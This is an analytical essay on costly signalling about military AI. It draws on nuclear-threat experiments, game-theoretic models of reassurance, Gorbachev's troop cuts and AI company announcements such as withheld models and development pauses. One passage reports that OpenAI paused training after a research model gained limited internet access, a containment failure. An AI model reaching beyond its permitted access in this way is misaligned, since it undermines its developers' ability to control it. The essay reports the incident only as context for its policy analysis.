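| Opposition to defying Russia, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
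| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought Russia was only slightly more likely to carry out the automated threat than the ordinary one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But automation made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Russia, a statistically significant difference.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented threat. Neither explanation requires MPs to have believed that Putin was more determined to keep Estonia.

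The public experiments don't show such a belief either. Respondents judged whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon, not how much Putin wanted to win. When a machine controls the launch, someone can think nuclear use is more likely without thinking Putin is more resolved. The experiments are good evidence that automation can strengthen a threat in some conditions, but they don't show that announcing the automation reveals a hidden willingness to fight.

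The results on accidents suggest that fear played a large part in the public's response. In the first experiment, automation raised the estimated chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 percentage points, even if NATO did what Putin demanded. Respondents thought automation made defying Putin and obeying him more dangerous by about the same amount, so giving way would reduce the danger no more than it would under an ordinary threat. Yet more of them strongly opposed defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. It could also have the opposite effect if a government decided that it would not be safe until the system was disabled.

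Nuclear threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, both kinds of nuclear threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for a large rise in defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Even if Russia kept Estonia, it might later face a better-armed NATO.

The experiments differ most from a real crisis in what respondents knew. In both nuclear versions, respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the launch system "has been turned on." The experiments therefore assume the third premise, that a rival can check the claim. Real agencies might intercept the order, but they would find it much harder to establish that the software would launch a weapon and that nobody in Moscow could stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept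 that doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the threat, and they leave its effect for later research.

To make a threat like Putin's, China or the United States would also have to break its policy commitment to limit the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. A rival might then doubt that it would keep its new promise to let a machine decide.

### Automatic fire without nuclear weapons

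States could more easily try the same approach with conventional weapons. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade of weapons that choose and attack targets themselves. The defender tells an approaching fleet that the weapons are now in autonomous mode and will attack any vessel that crosses a certain line. Sacks argues that openly switching to this mode can show determination because humans no longer decide whether to fire.

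Sacks calls the blockade a tripwire if the weapons work reliably and the fleet knows it. If the weapons are unreliable but the defender has convinced the fleet otherwise, it is a bluff. The fleet's commander would see the same ships and hear the same warning in both cases. The commander also couldn't be sure that the defender had given up control. A driver who throws the steering wheel onto the road can't easily get it back, but an operator who has switched a weapon to autonomous mode may be able to switch it back.

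Even a reliable system that nobody could switch off would commit the defender only to the first shots. Once the weapons had sunk a ship, people in both capitals would decide whether to go on fighting. Zegart's distinction between starting a fight and sustaining one applies here too. A government unwilling to fight a long war could still set up the blockade, hoping that the fleet would turn back. The fleet's commander could be certain that the weapons would fire without knowing how long the defender would keep fighting.

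## Announcements meant to show restraint

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states will. A state that pulls its tanks back from a border takes such a risk because it becomes easier to attack, and an attack would harm it whether or not its own intentions were peaceful. But an aggressive state would also lose the chance to attack with those tanks, so it loses more by pulling them back.

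Displaying military strength makes a government look less restrained. A new drone swarm leaves its owner less exposed and better able to exploit a rival, and an aggressive government values those advantages more than a peaceful one does. The Atlas footage might reassure Taiwan slightly, because China gave up some surprise by showing it, but scrapping China's landing ships would be much better evidence of restraint. Governments that want to show restraint therefore mostly announce what they will give up or promise not to do.

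### How much to risk

Kydd developed the argument in a game with two rounds, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain and test. Each state is either peaceful or hostile, and neither knows the other's type. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate, for instance by limiting their forces, or to compete. They see each other's first choice before they make the second. The payoffs for one round are:

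| What happens | Payoff to a peaceful state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| This state competes while its rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both states compete | 0 | 0 |
| This state cooperates while its rival competes | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the first round matters half as much as the second, and each state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is peaceful. A peaceful state that cooperates in the first round loses 0.2 on average in that round but gains 0.4 in the second, because it can go on cooperating with a peaceful rival. Its net gain of 0.2 exceeds the 0.1 it would get by competing. A hostile state gets 0.2 by competing straight away, but only 0.1 by cooperating first and exploiting its rival later. Only peaceful states therefore cooperate in the first round, so a state's first-round choice shows whether it is peaceful or hostile.

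If the first round mattered only 30 per cent as much as the second, a hostile state would cooperate too, because it would risk little to set up a larger betrayal. At 80 per cent, even a peaceful state would refuse. With these payoffs, the signal works when the first round matters between 40 and about 67 per cent as much as the second. If the chance of facing a peaceful rival falls to 10 per cent, the range shrinks to 20 to 25 per cent. Kydd showed that some range always works, however little the states trust each other. But a government would have to find that range without knowing the other side's payoffs, and with little trust it would have almost no room for error.

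When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, peaceful players did recognise each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Even the most credible signals left players quite unsure whom they were facing.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the United Nations that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. According to the text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988), it would do so "unilaterally", without waiting for arms talks, and would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that the Soviet Union had about 5 million troops at the time, and that the cuts also covered 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems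 and 800 combat aircraft. Gorbachev also promised to bring home assault-landing and river-crossing units, which are more useful for invading than for defending.

A Soviet leader who hoped to invade Western Europe would have lost more from these cuts than one who did not. Gorbachev also took a political risk at home by making them. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that top generals had opposed the cuts. On the day of the speech, a Soviet spokesman announced that the chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had retired for "reasons of health." When Gorbachev presented the plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, he avoided saying how large the cuts would be.

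But a hostile leader might have seen advantages in the same policy. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, a sceptical American analysis, pointed out that Moscow was running short of recruits and would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. It also asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or on construction workers in uniform. And the policy threatened to weaken NATO. Senior Italian officials complained to an American envoy that they would struggle to maintain defence spending if their voters no longer feared Moscow. An aggressor would have welcomed that, which reduces the net cost of the signal.

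American officials were slow to accept the signal. Two weeks before the speech, US intelligence agencies had predicted that Moscow would prefer negotiated cuts and warned that it might pass off a reorganisation of its forces as a reduction. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) describes how, at about the time Gorbachev was announcing very large cuts, a senior CIA analyst was telling a Senate committee that talk of them was "totally unfounded". The president-elect, George H. W. Bush, told Gorbachev that he would need "a little time to review the issues". Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetorical.

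US officials learned more from watching the troops than from the speech. According to World History Commons' *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, US intelligence reported in October 1989 that the Soviet Union really was reducing its forces, but also reorganising them into a smaller, more modern and more effective army. Both the hopeful and the sceptical officials could find support in that. Bush had already proposed in May that both sides make cuts, partly to take the lead in the negotiations from Gorbachev, so his proposal is not clear evidence that the speech had convinced him.

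Gorbachev wanted to be open about the cuts but not about everything else. He told the Politburo that if the Soviet Union published its true military spending, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell." A government with peaceful intentions can still fear that disclosing its true strength would frighten people.

Gorbachev's cuts also helped to create the danger that a less peaceful leader would replace him. Anger in the armed forces contributed to the attempted coup of August 1991. If the coup had succeeded, its leaders would have inherited an army with fewer tanks and fewer troops near NATO's border. The withdrawals therefore gave the West some protection against Gorbachev's successors, which a promise alone would not have done.

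### Promising not to use a decisive lead

NATO could count Soviet tanks, and it had its own forces in case Gorbachev changed his mind. A state facing a rival with a decisive lead in AI might have no such protection. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival.

In the model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to strike before A becomes too strong. A strike lowers each side's payoff by $c$. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it lowers B's payoff by $V_B$, which is more than $c$. It is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive A but nothing to a restrained one. If A does not exploit the advantage, both sides get zero, apart from any signaling cost.

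Suppose that $c$ is 20, $V_B$ is 100 and $V_D$ is 200, and that B will strike unless A pays a sunk cost $m$. Each type of A will pay if

$$m < c \ \text{(restrained A)}, \qquad m < V_D + c \ \text{(aggressive A)}.$$

Being believed is worth 20 to a restrained A, which only avoids a strike, and 220 to an aggressive A, which avoids the strike and then gains dominance. An aggressive A will therefore copy any signal that a restrained A is willing to send, so sunk costs cannot separate the two types.

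A tied-hands cost works differently, because A incurs the penalty $m$ only if it exploits its lead. If the penalty is 150, an aggressive A will make the promise and break it, because it still gains 50. If the penalty is 200 or more, breaking the promise gains it nothing, so it holds back. The promise therefore restrains both types only if $m$ is at least $V_D$. B is then safe without knowing which type it faces, so reassurance can succeed even though the fourth premise fails.

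Patell and Guest also examine installment costs and reducible costs, and a version in which an aggressive A hates to leave its lead unused:

| Kind of cost | Can it restrain an aggressive A? | Can it reveal A's type? | Can it reveal A's type if an aggressive A would rather fight early than leave its lead unused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | No | No | No |
| Installment | No | No | No |
| Tied hands | Yes, if $m \geq V_D$ | No | Yes |
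| Reducible | Yes, if $m \geq V_D$ | No | Yes |

The last column uses different payoffs. An aggressive A might worry that B would catch up if A did not use its lead. If A considers that outcome at least as bad as an early war, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least $V_D + c$ (220 here), it will refuse to promise and accept a strike instead. Only a restrained A will promise, so B learns which type A is, but there is still a war with every aggressive A.

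The model's conclusion is more pessimistic than Kydd's because an aggressor gives up less by pretending. In Kydd's game, a hostile state that cooperates passes up a chance to exploit its rival now. In Patell and Guest's, A has no such chance until later, and its only alternative to signalling is a strike that both types want to avoid, so an aggressive A misses no opportunity by pretending. It would even give up half of its future advantage, because the other half is still better than a war.

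Giving up capability could still prevent a strike by protecting B. If A gave up so much that B would lose only 15 from being exploited, B would have no reason to lose 20 by striking, even if it were certain that A was aggressive. The pessimistic conclusion about signalling is also specific to this model. Yoder and Haynes cite other work, some of it their own, in which states can reassure each other while the balance of power is shifting.

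### When power changes

Patell and Guest call one difficulty the power-shift problem. A signal sent today has to be informative about a future in which the sender is far stronger. A penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

This greatly weakens audience costs. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state responsible, but a state with a decisive lead might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling by force, but they doubt this would be enough to make it keep its promise.

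Patell and Guest consider material penalties more promising, such as forfeiting assets that a third party holds in escrow. Money would be a poor choice, because an aggressive government could wait until it got the money back and then attack. They suggest AI chips instead. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked, while that country could seize or destroy them. But an aggressive United States might capture the chips as it attacked, and nobody knows how many would be enough to deter it. That number might be more than any American government would agree to.

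The United States could also try to make exploitation impossible, for example with weapons that cannot fire until an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to be sure that the United States could not trick or alter these weapons, had no others, and was not using its AI systems to build new ones without the same limits.

### When intentions change

The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive, either because new leaders replace it or because power changes the old ones. Let $p$ be the chance of this happening before A can exploit its lead. Even if B is certain that A is restrained today, it expects to lose $pV_B$ by waiting, compared with $c$ by striking. It will hold back only if

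$$p \leq \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

With $c$ at 20 and $V_B$ at 100, the limit is 0.2. If each American election had a 10 per cent chance of replacing a restrained government with an aggressive one that then stayed aggressive, the total risk would be 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three, so B could wait through two but not three.

This limit applies only if the new government would exploit its lead despite any penalty its predecessor had accepted. If the penalty exceeded anything a later government could hope to gain, B would not need to care who was in power. But new leaders might value dominance more than anyone expected when the penalty was set.

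Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make a change of leaders less dangerous. The United States could put people with a record of restraint in charge of its most secret weapons programmes, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A sudden attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

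Even a sincere measure of this kind can alarm a rival. If Washington announced new rules for secret weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive lead.

### Why uncertainty can help

Patell and Guest find restraint more feasible if rivals have doubts. A rival has the most reason to strike if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it against that rival. The rival's risk from waiting depends on all three conditions.

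Suppose B puts the chance of each of the first two at 80 per cent and the chance of the third at 40 per cent. Its overall risk is then about 26 per cent, above the 20 per cent limit, so it strikes. If American measures reduce the third figure to 30 per cent, the risk falls to about 19 per cent and B waits. But if B were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the same measures would leave the risk at 30 per cent, and B would strike anyway. Modest evidence of restraint can therefore prevent a war as long as B also doubts that the United States would get that advantage.

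Capability announcements can remove those doubts. If Washington convinced Beijing that it was about to gain a decisive lead, it would have to offer much stronger proof that it would not use that lead. Weaker proof would be enough if its rivals expected to catch up soon, because Washington's promise would have to hold only until then.

Some scholars doubt that a decisive lead is possible. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. This is partly because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A state might strike to prevent a decisive lead that was never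 technically possible, so reassurance could help even if Fearon is right.

### Whether rivals could trust such a promise

Hendrycks and Khoja think this kind of trust is impossible. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that an American promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. They would rather rely on the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

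The example of Russia is a strong objection to relying on a verbal assurance, which is cheap talk, but a weaker objection to relying on escrow or other material commitments. B also needs only enough trust to keep its risk below $c/V_B$. But that limit falls as B's possible loss grows. If B stood to lose 1,000 from exploitation instead of 100, it would strike at any risk above 2 per cent, and few political commitments could provide that much confidence. Hendrycks and Khoja's conclusion is therefore strongest if a decisive lead would threaten a rival's survival.

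In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that several countries will be powerful in AI and that Chinese success in it is not an existential threat to the United States, which is protected by its nuclear weapons. They recommend a grand strategy of restraint, in which Washington would use force less, give up some commitments abroad and concentrate on economic strength.

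They mean this to serve American interests and do not claim that it would convince China of American intentions. It would probably be a weak signal, because the strategy would save money and help American AI companies grow, which an aggressive government preparing for a later conflict would also want. It would also replace some soldiers with drones. A Chinese analyst might find fewer American troops in Asia reassuring, but could see the growth in American AI as preparation for dominance.

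Lonergan and Jensen disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja mainly about how much a state could lose by falling behind. If the loss would be small, rivals would need little reassurance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage but call the race a trust dilemma, in which both sides would do best if neither raced. Two peaceful states in Kydd's game are in the same position, and each still has to convince the other that it is peaceful.

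### What governments have promised

Governments have so far relied on commitments that require them to give up little. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. States that endorse it agree that they should, among other things, test their military AI systems, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

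CSET, which has studied signalling about military AI and autonomy, counts commitments of this kind as "tying hands", but the declaration constrains governments only weakly. It is not legally binding, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an army had tested its software properly. Most of its provisions would also suit a government planning an attack. The original text included a more demanding commitment, to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed that November left it out.

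CSET also warns that a government's signals can contradict each other, and recommends that rivals discuss them in advance and practise interpreting them in tabletop exercises. American policy illustrates the problem. The Biden administration launched the declaration, but the strategy Hegseth issued in January 2026 aims to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" (quoted in Quaranto's essay *Rethinking the AI Arms Race*). The strategy does not break the declaration, because a government can pursue dominance and still test its weapons. But a Chinese official who had taken the declaration as evidence of lasting American restraint would have had reason to reconsider.

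On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up any weapons, and neither could check whether the other was keeping its word. Both probably wanted humans to keep control anyway, so the statement was little evidence of goodwill. Biden was also about to leave office, and Donald Trump had been elected to succeed him eleven days earlier.

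The statement does raise the penalty for threatening a rival with automated nuclear launch, because the threat would openly violate it. A government that secretly built a system like Perimeter would face no such penalty unless somebody discovered the system.

The two countries give up even less by talking. American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Patell and Guest consider such diplomacy weak evidence by itself, but see two uses for regular meetings. New leaders can renew old assurances, which helps with the type-shift problem, and each side can find out whether the other believes its assurances. Fujimoto and Benz describe the related approach of confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. These are easier to start than a treaty, but they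 take away less of a state's ability to attack. Treaties can also lapse, as the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads did in February 2026.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will promote the idea as G20 president in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026), the planned Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

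Britain has given up little so far by making the proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. A law that restricted British companies first would be a more costly signal, but China and the United States might welcome it without copying it. Britain is also not the country whose lead in AI others fear most. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Britain's chosen role as an honest broker.

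The compact could become a more informative signal if the United States and China joined it and let independent inspectors examine their military AI, because inspections would hurt a government that was hiding a planned attack more than one that wasn't. Rivals would learn much less from a promise to keep humans in control, because a human can also order an attack.

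## Announcements made by companies

Private companies have built much of America's military AI. Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. These companies also sell to the public, and they announce what their models can do partly to attract buyers. Foreign governments study the same announcements for evidence of American power.

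In the examples so far, a single government paid for the signal and later decided how to act. A company, by contrast, may profit from its announcement, in which case it has paid nothing overall. It also doesn't decide whether its country goes to war, and the government that does may not share the company's aims.

### When an announcement pays for itself

Unlike a government that gives away a military secret, a company that reveals a powerful model attracts customers, investors and job applicants. It can benefit even from declaring a model too dangerous to sell, because the warning also advertises the model's capabilities.

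Suppose a company has a model that criminals could misuse, and withholding it for two months would cost 40 in lost sales. A careful company values preventing the misuse at 30, and a careless one values it at 5. If announcing that the model is being withheld also brings either company publicity worth 20, withholding is worth 50 to the careful company and 25 to the careless one, so only the careful company will do it. But if the publicity is worth 40, withholding is worth 45 to the careless company, so it will withhold the model too, and outsiders won't be able to tell from the announcement which kind of company made it.

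A careless company may also withhold a model because doing so costs it little, even if the publicity isn't very valuable. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* points out that AI developers have been short of computing power, and a company that couldn't have served many new customers loses few sales by turning them away. If the shortage cut the lost sales to 20, the careless company would withhold the model even if the publicity were worth only 20. Stratechery also describes how competitors, mainly Chinese ones, "distil" a leading model soon after its release by training their own models on its answers, and then offer something similar more cheaply. Withholding a model delays this, which also benefits careful and careless companies alike.

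### When the government has other aims

Even perfect evidence about a company may reveal little about its government. Suppose a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive, and that a leading AI company has a 60 per cent chance of being careful under a restrained government and 50 per cent under an aggressive one. Proof that the company is careful then raises the rival's estimate that the government is restrained from 50 to only about 55 per cent. If the government chose the company's leaders and approved its plans, the chances of the company being careful might instead be 90 and 10 per cent, and the same proof would raise the estimate to 90 per cent.

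The rival therefore has to judge how much control the government has, which is often unclear. In the United States, officials now evaluate advanced models and approve their public release but reveal little about the process, according to CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a notice of an article on the subject. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington had no strong objection to an approved release, but would find it much harder to tell whether Washington had wanted the release or had asked the company to change the model first.

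### CSET's case study of model releases

CSET warned in its 2023 brief that companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are based, and that they may think about costs differently from governments. In a case study of language models, CSET described two companies that it thought had gone beyond public statements. OpenAI published a "system card", a document about a model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them, when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude, until another company had put out a similarly capable product.

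CSET considered the cost of the delay to be the revenue Anthropic might have earned by releasing Claude earlier. It classed this as an installment cost, because Anthropic would lose the money over time and could not recover it. CSET thought Anthropic was trying to promote responsible norms in the industry and avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged, rather than to win a larger share of the market later.

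The delay was probably a better signal than the system card. OpenAI could publish a frank account of GPT-4's flaws and still sell the model, whereas a company that cared only about market share would have been reluctant to give up months of sales. But a company whose chatbot wasn't ready would also have waited, and could have described the delay as restraint afterwards. A reputation for caution can also attract customers later, whatever the company's motive. Outsiders can't know about a delay unless the company tells them that it had a product to release.

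Both examples concern how a company treats its customers and competitors. Even if a foreign government accepted all of CSET's analysis, it would know no more about what the US government would do with a lead in military AI.

### How rivals read AlphaGo and DeepSeek

Foreign governments don't always distinguish a company from its home state. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent company, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (Xiao, 2025) examines the effect on China's armed forces using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. It uses the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining cases that the event did not affect. Chinese military publications on AI increased significantly after AlphaGo's win, which Xiao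 calls a "Sputnik moment" for China.

The texts suggest why, since Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to American power. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao concludes that these researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities." *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports that the Chinese military also took AlphaGo's victory, along with AI's success at poker, as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming. AlphaStar, a later DeepMind system that played the computer game StarCraft II, inspired a Chinese wargaming program called AlphaWar.

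DeepMind was trying to win a board game, and there is no sign that it or Washington meant the AlphaGo match as a message to Beijing. The match still seems to have influenced Chinese military research, which is good evidence that company announcements matter. But the influence came through beliefs about ability, and Xiao's findings don't show that Chinese researchers thought the United States had become more willing to fight. Articles also cost less to produce than weapons, and some of their writers may have used AlphaGo to promote research they already wanted to do, as the Soviet defence industry did with Reagan's missile-defence programme.

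The reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek was more varied. The first response to its R1 model, released in January 2025, was commercial. On 27 January President Trump said the model should be a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

Beijing claimed DeepSeek's R1 model as a national success. In *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang placed DeepSeek in a line of Chinese achievements that began with atomic bombs, missiles and satellites. He also said that technology should benefit everyone and that China was ready to share it. DeepSeek had already let anyone download R1. A government that thought the model gave it a military advantage, and planned to use that advantage, would have had reason to prevent the release. But Beijing may not have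 foreseen how good the model would be, and it gained prestige from the release whatever its plans were.

By April, American legislators were describing DeepSeek as part of the Chinese state's campaign against the United States. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. The committee said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington had designated a Chinese military company, and that it had very probably copied American models. In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, beyond access to its open models (Taipei Times, 2025). In its version of the same story, The Japan Times (2025) described a growing belief in Washington that DeepSeek was less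 capable than it had seemed and had relied heavily on American technology.

American officials had become more suspicious of DeepSeek's intentions and less impressed by its abilities. R1's performance can't explain both changes, and a company with no military ties could have released an equally good model. The officials based their suspicions on what they said DeepSeek had done with data, restricted chips and military clients.

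### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page system card for the model and said it was too good at hacking to release broadly in a responsible way. Instead, Anthropic gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before less careful developers had similar models.

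Outsiders soon confirmed part of the claim. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The jump makes the decision to withhold the model easier to justify, because attackers most need help exploiting flaws. Defenders mainly need help finding flaws to repair, so the value of Project Glasswing is less certain.

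Whether the decision distinguished a careful company from a careless one depends on its net cost. Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model, but not for long. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In the meantime, it had attracted a great deal of attention from customers that an AI company would like to impress. *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026), published two weeks after the announcement, describes a response that involved several of the largest American banks and a separate call with leaders from Apple, xAI, Google and Microsoft.

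Anthropic's leaders had seen a company do this before, when OpenAI declared its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full in February 2019, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the team that built GPT-2, and that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made the public case for withholding it. This history fits both a sceptic's view that the episode was practice in publicity and an admirer's view that it showed a consistent concern about misuse, which began before either man had Anthropic to promote.

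Other companies were also restricting their best models by late April, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in *TIME* that gives OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as another example. All of these companies may have been careful, but once restriction is normal, even a careless company has an extra reason to restrict its models too, because refusing would make it stand out. The announcement of Mythos is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, even though the danger it described was partly real.

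A foreign government could learn more from the repairs to software flaws than from the decision to withhold the model. A state that planned to attack through such flaws would want them to remain secret, but repairing a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update, including that state's enemies. An aggressive government would therefore lose more from the repairs than a restrained one. But Anthropic and its partners were making the repairs, so they are evidence of the US government's intent only if it could have stopped them. A rival also can't tell whether American intelligence agencies knew of other flaws and kept them secret for later use.

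### Pausing, and promising to pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Raschka calculated that the best closed models were three months ahead of the best open-weight one. The eleven-day pause was about an eighth of that lead, so it was a small but real sacrifice.

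The pause is evidence that the company doesn't value speed above everything else, since a company that did would have kept going. It doesn't show that the company cares about public safety, because a purely selfish company might also have paused to avoid another containment failure, which could have damaged its own systems or led to lawsuits and tighter regulation.

Outsiders also had no easy way to check OpenAI's announcement, because they could not see whether its chips had stopped training one model or moved on to another. Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* models companies whose systems improve with more development time but which are tempted to release them early to get ahead of competitors. In the model, companies can sustain a voluntary delay if others can observe the commitment and detect anyone who breaks it.

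The changes OpenAI made after the pause would be easier to inspect. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which an inspector could time. These restrictions may also slow OpenAI's work for as long as it keeps them, so they are installment costs. A company that wanted only to calm its critics would be tempted to drop them later.

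OpenAI's pause was also a limited signal of national restraint to foreign governments, because other American companies remained free to train their models and the United States could continue without slowing down much. A US government order for every American developer to pause would have been far more informative.

A company can also promise to pause development, which ties its hands if somebody will punish it for breaking the promise. Anthropic had publicly committed to pausing development if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities, whether or not competitors did the same. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The company cited pressure from competitors and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026).

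Some people did try to penalise Anthropic for this. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called it "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. But the statement came nine months after the decision, and it also criticised Anthropic for racing to build the self-improving AI that it warned about. Anthropic continued to release leading models and prepared to sell shares to the public.

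Going back on its promise did Anthropic some harm, though apparently not much. The company seems to have judged that falling behind would be worse than the criticism, which it may have reduced by changing its policy openly instead of violating it in secret. A government generally needs the other parties' agreement to amend a treaty, but a company can rewrite its own policy. A rival should give little weight to a pledge that a company can change on its own.

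Anthropic may have meant to pause when it made the promise and then found that its competitors would not. Whether it was sincere hardly matters to a foreign government trying to predict what American developers will do.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the same month, Anthropic accepted much heavier consequences to keep a different commitment. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the account in a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the language.

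According to Axios, Hegseth threatened either to cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model to the military's needs. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

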